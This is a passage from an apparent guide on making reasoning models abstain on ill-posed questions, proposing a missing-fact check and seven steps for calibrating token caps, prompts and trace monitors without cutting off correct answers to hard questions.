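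A short check after the stop could separate the two cases better than the signal alone. The software could ask the model whether the answer depends on a fact missing from the question. If so, the model should name the fact and give two possible values that lead to different answers. For James's sprints, 60 metres gives 540 and 100 metres gives 900, so the answer depends on the length. If the model can't find two such values, the question may just be hard. For a contradiction, the model should instead quote the two conflicting statements. None of these papers tests such a check, but it would take perhaps a hundred tokens, and another program or a person can verify the result.

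### Choosing and checking a method

1. List what the service can reach. If it sees only final replies, the choice is between a prompt and a cap. If it sees the whole trace, it can count phrases. Probes need a model that the service runs itself.

2. Estimate what a correct answer, a wrong answer and an unnecessary refusal are worth to the users. For homework help, a few cents of extra tokens may be the limit. For a research problem, it may be right to have no automatic stop at all and to let a person decide.

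3. Collect matched pairs like those the service will receive, including the hardest sound questions that the model can still solve. Easy questions alone will make almost any stopping rule look safe.

4. Run the model on all of them with a generous limit and no intervention. Record how long each trace is and whether the answer is right. Set the cap above the length of nearly all the correct traces on the hard questions, not above the average.

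5. Add the prompt to look for missing information, and measure again. Use a monitor only if too many runaway traces remain, and set its threshold on sound questions that include hard ones. Then test it on a different set, preferably from another source.

6. Report the results for hard questions separately. The figure to watch is the share of eventually correct traces that the method stops. If it stops none of 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Also count how often an abstention names the right fault, and include the tokens spent on trial answers and checks.

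7. After launch, let a small random share of the stopped traces run on out of the users' sight. If some of them reach correct answers, the threshold is too strict for the questions people now ask. Repeat the test whenever the model changes, because a new model may use different phrases, and an old probe won't fit its activations.
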